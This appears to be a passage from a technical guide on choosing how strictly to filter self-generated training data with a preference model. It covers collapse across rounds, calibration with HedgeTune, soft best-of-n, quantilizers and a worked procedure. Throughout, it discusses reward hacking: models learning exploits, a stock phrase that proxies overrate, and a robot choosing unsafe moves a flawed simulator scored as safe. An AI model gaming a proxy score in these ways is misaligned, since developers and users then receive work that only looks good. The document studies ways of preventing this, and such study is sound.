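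Outputs that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions, so some variety can survive. A pass-or-fail filter creates many ties, because all correct programs get the same verdict. A preference model rarely gives two different rewrites exactly the same score, so the loop could end with a single rewrite for each prompt. Real training sets are also finite, so a rare good answer can disappear because the model didn't happen to sample it.

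Mixing in original data limits the narrowing. If half of each training set comes from the original model's unfiltered outputs, no output can fall below half of its original probability, however many rounds follow. Ferbach and colleagues proved that even with original data mixed in, the average of e^r stays above its starting level.

The original data also dilutes the filter's mistakes, but selection keeps adding them back. In the exploit example, if original rewrites make up half the data in each round, the share of exploits after three rounds of best-of-4 is 34% instead of 96%. With more rounds, the share approaches 49%.

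*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found a similar limit in image generators when some of the selections were malicious. Real images moved the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited number wasn't enough to defend against those selections.

New ratings can also cause problems. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people whose preferences change along with the model's outputs, and finds that preferences could drift and variety could collapse. For example, if the company's raters get used to the stock phrase, a preference model updated with their new ratings might reward it even more. The company could check for this by also testing each new preference model on some older comparisons.

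### Existing ability and new ability

Variety can shrink even when the filter makes no mistakes. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) asked whether repeated training helps a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. Strozzi's method is in the same family as *STaR* and ReST (Reinforced Self-Training, from 2023).

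Strozzi gave Qwen3-4B two examples of a text transformation and had it write programs to reproduce it. An exact checker kept the programs that also worked on examples withheld from the model. Strozzi trained the model on those programs, then repeated the process with the improved model. The table gives the share of test tasks with at least one correct attempt.

| Tasks | Attempts | Original model | After two rounds |
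|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the original with 8 attempts but worse with 64, and the result at 64 held in all four repetitions of the training. The model had become more likely to write certain solutions and less likely to find others. Gains also shrank in the second round. With 8 attempts, the average gain fell from 7.2 points to 1.9 on easy tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard tasks.

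This narrowing wasn't visible in the training data. The average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, even as the trained model solved fewer tasks when given 64 attempts at each. The company therefore can't rely on the variety of its accepted rewrites to detect narrowing, and also has to sample from the trained model.

Strozzi tested one small model on one kind of artificial task for only two rounds. The exact checker may explain the result, since it can reinforce only programs the model already writes. Zhou and colleagues saw no reversal over three rounds with up to 32 attempts per task. Strozzi also notes that prolonged reinforcement learning has reportedly solved problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

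Most users see only one answer, so the company may accept less variety if the answers are more reliable. But the next round of filtering depends on that variety, because even a very strict filter has little to choose from when the 16 rewrites for a prompt are nearly identical.

### Strictness from round to round

The more rounds the company runs with the same preference model, the less strict each round should be. If its measurements show that quality holds up to best-of-16 in a single round, it could use two rounds of best-of-4 or four rounds of best-of-2 for the same total selection. Two rounds of best-of-16 would amount to best-of-256, far beyond what it had tested. Later rounds should be stricter only if the company has retrained the preference model and found that it ranks the current model's outputs more reliably.

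If the verifier is accurate, the standard can stay the same in every round. As the model improves, more of its outputs pass and the selection pressure falls on its own. In one series of game-writing experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the pass rate rose from 4.6% to 17.5%, so the selection pressure fell from 3.1 to 1.7 nats per round.

The company needs to retrain a preference model before the total selection since its last update starts to lower true quality. It can't tell when that will happen from the preference scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that if the verifier is the only source of feedback, no one can tell which accepted answers are correct, even from a complete record of a reinforcement-learning run. The company therefore needs independent ratings of a sample from each round. If the preference scores keep rising while those ratings level off, it should stop and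 collect new comparisons.

Independent checks may have to be frequent. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the exact checker in one of every 10 training steps largely repaired the errors that had caused a plateau. Preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning. If the company's model has learned to use a stock phrase, retraining the preference model may not remove it, and the company may also have to exclude rewrites that contain the phrase.

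## Ways to choose the strictness

The company can use independent ratings to decide when to stop, and also to compare strictness settings before it trains anything. If trusted raters judge a sample of rewrites that the preference model has already scored, the company can estimate how good its selected rewrites would be at each setting.

### Calibrating on trusted scores

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm called HedgeTune. It relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter, so quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

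The theorem requires that a stricter setting multiply each output's probability by a factor that increases with the output's score. Best-of-n meets this condition. For example, going from best-of-4 to best-of-16 multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by 4u^12, which increases with u.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality. This is too broad, because their proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The guarantee does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. But suppose rewrites are bad below the 30th percentile of scores, good from there to the 95th, bad from there to the 99.9th and good above that. The share of good rewrites then peaks at 83% at n = 3, falls to 9% by n = 80 and rises to 95% by n = 3,000. Real preference models probably rarely behave like this, and a company that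 only considers n up to 16 can calculate the result for every n instead of assuming a single peak.

For best-of-n, the peak is where:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

Here r(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile u. The rest of the expression is the rate at which the winner's chance of coming from that percentile changes as n grows. This rate is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 16 that is the 93.9th percentile, so a slightly larger n replaces some winners from below it with winners from above it. If the new winners are better on average than the ones they replace, n should increase. At the best n, the two groups are equally good on average. For the preference model whose top 5% are worthless exploits, the solution is n = 3.94, which matches the earlier finding that best-of-4 works best.

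HedgeTune solves the equation from data:

1. The developer collects outputs that have both a proxy score and a trusted score, from people or from a model too expensive to use on the whole pool.
2. The algorithm replaces each proxy score with its percentile.
3. For a trial value of n, it multiplies each trusted score by (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) and adds up the results. A positive total means that a larger n would help, and a negative total means that a smaller one would.
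4. It narrows the range until the total reaches zero, then rounds n to a whole number.

The total is also zero at a low point, so the developer should check that quality really falls on both sides of the answer.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method with a flaw they had created. A small model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and they treated a reward model's scores as true quality. The proxy gave the same scores, except that it reversed the order of the best summaries. True quality rose and then fell as n grew, and HedgeTune located the peak. They also tried a softer form of selection, which doesn't always take the top-scoring output. Even when the proxy misranked only the top 5% of summaries, tuned soft selection did about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50, measured by the chance that the selected summary clearly beat a random one. The flaw was mild,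 since all the misranked summaries were good.

The second test used proxies whose flaws arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. In half of the runs, they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each proxy then ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where true quality peaked and then fell, calibration found a setting at the peak. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection. The researchers note that a developer without gold scores can search for a good setting by trial and error.

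Calibration has two main weaknesses. It measures the selected outputs rather than the model trained on them, and it needs many ratings near the top of the ranking. With 500 ratings of randomly chosen outputs, the estimate for best-of-16 is about as precise as one from 60 ratings of actual winners, and the estimate for best-of-100 is only as precise as one from 10 ratings of winners.

### Soft best-of-n

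Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring rewrite, the company can make high scorers more likely to be chosen. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the chance of picking candidate i is:

e^(r_i/λ) / (e^(r_1/λ) + … + e^(r_n/λ))

Here r_i is the candidate's score and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches a random choice. (Khalaf and colleagues multiply by λ instead of dividing, so a large λ makes their selection strict.) The table shows each of four candidates' chance of being selected.

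| Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 28% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| −1 | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |

With enough candidates, this rule comes close to the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is at least 0.5, sixteen candidates are enough to get within 0.1 nats of the ideal distribution. But that distribution is ideal only for the proxy score, so the company still needs trusted ratings to choose λ.

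The size of the scores also matters here, while best-of-n uses only their order. A rewrite whose score is far too high would be chosen almost every time. Khalaf and colleagues prevent this by replacing the scores with percentiles.

Soft selection mainly helps a company that has drawn too many candidates. In the exploit example, the best soft setting on percentiles gives an average quality of 0.59 when there are many candidates, compared with 0.39 for best-of-16 and 0.62 for best-of-4.

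Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found limited benefits in a robotics study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They had a robot-control model propose 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. They added errors to the simulator, then measured how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule.

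| Error in the simulator | Always taking the top score | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Without any selection, the rate was 43.8%, so soft selection added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Safety violations also fell. Each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers picked the best of four soft settings on the same episodes they used to report it, which probably inflates the gains. The best setting differed for each kind of error, so a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a filter can't choose the temperature in advance.

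### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the quantilizer, an idea by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor, whose paper appeared in 2016. A quantilizer takes possible actions from a base distribution that the designer trusts, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by expected value, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

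A cut-off filter works the same way. If the company keeps the top sixteenth of the rewrites for each prompt and weights them equally, its training set is a sample from a quantilizer whose base distribution is the model's own output.

Taylor's main result limits the expected harm that the score doesn't measure. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so expected harm rises to at most 1/q times its original level. That is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. If one rewrite in 100,000 contains dangerous advice, such rewrites can make up at most one in 6,250 of the top sixteenth and one in 1,000 of the top 1%, even if the preference model gives them all its highest scores. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected value.

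Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result in a form that a developer can use to choose q. Let k be the average amount by which the score overstates quality in the unfiltered pool. If the score can overstate quality but never understate it, the average quality of the selected outputs is at least:

average score of the selected outputs − k/q

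Suppose that scores are normally distributed and k is 0.05 standard deviations.

| Share kept | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Top sixteenth | 1.97 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The guarantee is strongest when the company keeps about the top tenth. A smaller k would justify a stricter filter. The real result will usually be better than the guarantee, which assumes that all the hidden harm is in the highest-scoring outputs.

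The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe on average. It also weakens with repeated selection, because the factor of 1/q multiplies each round. If the score can understate quality without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, Carey proves that either plain imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee, never a quantilizer.

Carey's experiments resemble the company's loop. For each of three simple games, Carey ranked human demonstrations by a flawed score and trained agents, called quantilizers, to imitate only the top share. In one game, a jumping robot was meant to travel far without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Agents trained to maximize the flawed scores did badly in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them. But compared with agents that imitated all the demonstrations, the quantilizers did clearly better only in the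 jumping game, when they imitated the top 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee against disaster, so such a guarantee doesn't mean that filtering will improve on unfiltered data.

A quantilizer still includes the outputs with the highest scores. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, one participant proposed sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead. Others replied that such a cap makes sense if most of the danger lies in outputs with extreme scores, or if the score becomes less reliable fast enough near the top. Without evidence of either, a cap just discards what may be the best outputs. A cap can help a lot when there is such evidence. In the exploit example, removing the top 5% and keeping the next 10% would give an average quality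 of 0.90, better than any cut-off without a cap.

### Marking down unusual outputs

Another approach lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume that these are the outputs least like the ones the reward model normally sees. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary outputs. The network makes larger errors on unusual outputs, so its prediction error becomes a penalty:

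adjusted score = original score − λ × prediction error

The method then keeps the output with the highest adjusted score. Training the network requires prompts and the model's own answers, but no human labels.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from a model with 3 billion parameters. They used the OASST reward model, which also lowered accuracy at high n in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the answers it selected were right 79.3% of the time at the best n, but only 71.5% of the time at n = 512. Adding the penalty raised these figures to 82.6% and 81.1%, which reduced the decline from 7.8 percentage points to 1.5.

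The results at n = 512 on all three sets of problems show a less encouraging pattern:

| Problems | Reward model | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Even on GSM8K, the reward model added less than a point. The penalty may have helped partly by detecting bad formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

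The company should be careful with this method because an unusual rewrite isn't necessarily a bad one. A thoughtful answer to a rare dilemma might look unfamiliar and be rejected in favor of a bland one, which would narrow the training set further. The penalty would also miss the comforting stock phrase. If one rewrite in ten contains it, the network will have learned to treat it as normal. The method is better at catching rare, strange failures than common ones that the preference model scores highly.

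### A procedure for the company

The company can combine parts of these methods without adopting any of them whole:

1. It scores all 160,000 rewrites and ranks the 16 for each prompt. Ranking within prompts prevents the filter from favouring subjects that the preference model scores highly.
2. Trusted raters judge 1,000 rewrites without seeing the scores, with 200 from each of five bands of rank. A random sample would include only about 62 top-ranked rewrites, too few to reveal a problem there.
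3. The company plots the share of good rewrites in each band. This tests whether a higher score really means higher quality.
4. It sets a floor below the lowest band worth training on. If the top band is clearly worse than the one below it, the company also sets a cap. The floor keeps out mediocre rewrites, and the cap keeps out those that the preference model overrates most.
5. It trains a model at each of two or three promising settings, with the same prompts and the same number of examples. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the amount of data or the mix of subjects.
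6. People, or a judge that played no part in the filtering, compare the trained models on new prompts. The original preference model would reward any of its own mistakes that the models had learned.

Suppose the ratings are as follows. The last column gives the share of best-of-4 winners that would come from each band if the company drew 4 of the 16 rewrites at random and kept the best.

| Rank among the 16 | Judged good | Share of best-of-4 winners |
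|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 25% |
| 2 | 70% | 20% |
| 3–4 | 66% | 28% |
| 5–8 | 55% | 23% |
| 9–16 | 40% | 4% |

The company can use these figures to estimate the result of any rule that selects by rank. Best-of-16 would give 52% good rewrites, barely more than the 50% from choosing at random. Best-of-4 would give 60%, picking at random from the top four ranks 64%, and picking from ranks 2 to 4 67%. Each estimate has to weight the bands by how often the rule selects from them. A plain average of all 1,000 ratings would overweight the top ranks, because the sample deliberately over-represents them.

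With 200 ratings in a band, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The 18-point gap between ranks 1 and 2 is large enough to justify a cap, but a 5-point gap wouldn't be.

The company could then train one model on a random pick from ranks 2 to 4, one on a random pick from the top four and one on the best-of-16 winners. Each rule selects one rewrite per prompt, so each model gets 10,000 examples. A fourth model trained on unfiltered random picks would show whether the filter helps at all, the check Lambert recommends. A comparison on 1,000 new prompts can detect a win rate that differs from 50% by more than about 3 points. If the win rate between two settings is closer to 50% than that, the company has no good reason to prefer the stricter one.

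The raters should also note prompts where even the high-ranked rewrites are poor, because the procedure would still keep one of those rewrites. The company can generate more rewrites for those prompts or improve its instructions. Dropping the prompts would remove hard cases, which strict filters already tend to lose.

Ratings of 16 rewrites per prompt provide little evidence about stricter settings. Before trying best-of-64, the company should generate 64 rewrites for each of a few hundred prompts and have raters judge the top-ranked ones. It should also repeat the ratings when it changes the preference model, since a model trained on more comparisons may allow stricter filtering.

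### When to improve the filter instead

If the share of good rewrites is about the same in every band, the score contains almost no information about quality, and moving the threshold can't help. The company needs a better filter or better candidates.

The bad rewrites in the top band can also show what to fix. If most of them contain the same comforting phrase, the company can reject rewrites with that phrase or add comparisons that teach the preference model not to reward it. A cap would be worse, because it would discard the 52% of top-ranked rewrites that are good and leave the phrase in the lower bands. If the bad rewrites have nothing in common, a cap or a looser setting is reasonable.

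Some errors will pass any threshold. Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that removed every movement the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the best progress score. When the simulator had wrong object positions, the rule still chose unsafe movements. Over the same set of decisions, it did so 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The simulator had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have caught them.

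Adding a second filter can help if it makes different mistakes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several scorers in a weighted sum and chooses the weights that give the best results on a small trusted sample. A scorer can receive a negative weight if its scores are mostly wrong. In a simple model where all the scorers are equally accurate and have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred scorers are slightly less useful than two independent ones. The company would therefore gain little from training several preference models on the same comparisons.

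The weights also need a representative sample. Khattar and colleagues used this method to reweight the simulator's safety and progress scores. When the arm responded too strongly, weights fitted on three tasks raised safe completion on the other 57 slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. When the object positions were wrong, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

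The company can also use the 1,000 ratings to retrain the preference model, because they include many of the high-scoring rewrites that the model is most likely to score wrongly. The company then needs new ratings to choose a threshold for the retrained model, because that model will look more accurate than it is on rewrites it was trained on.
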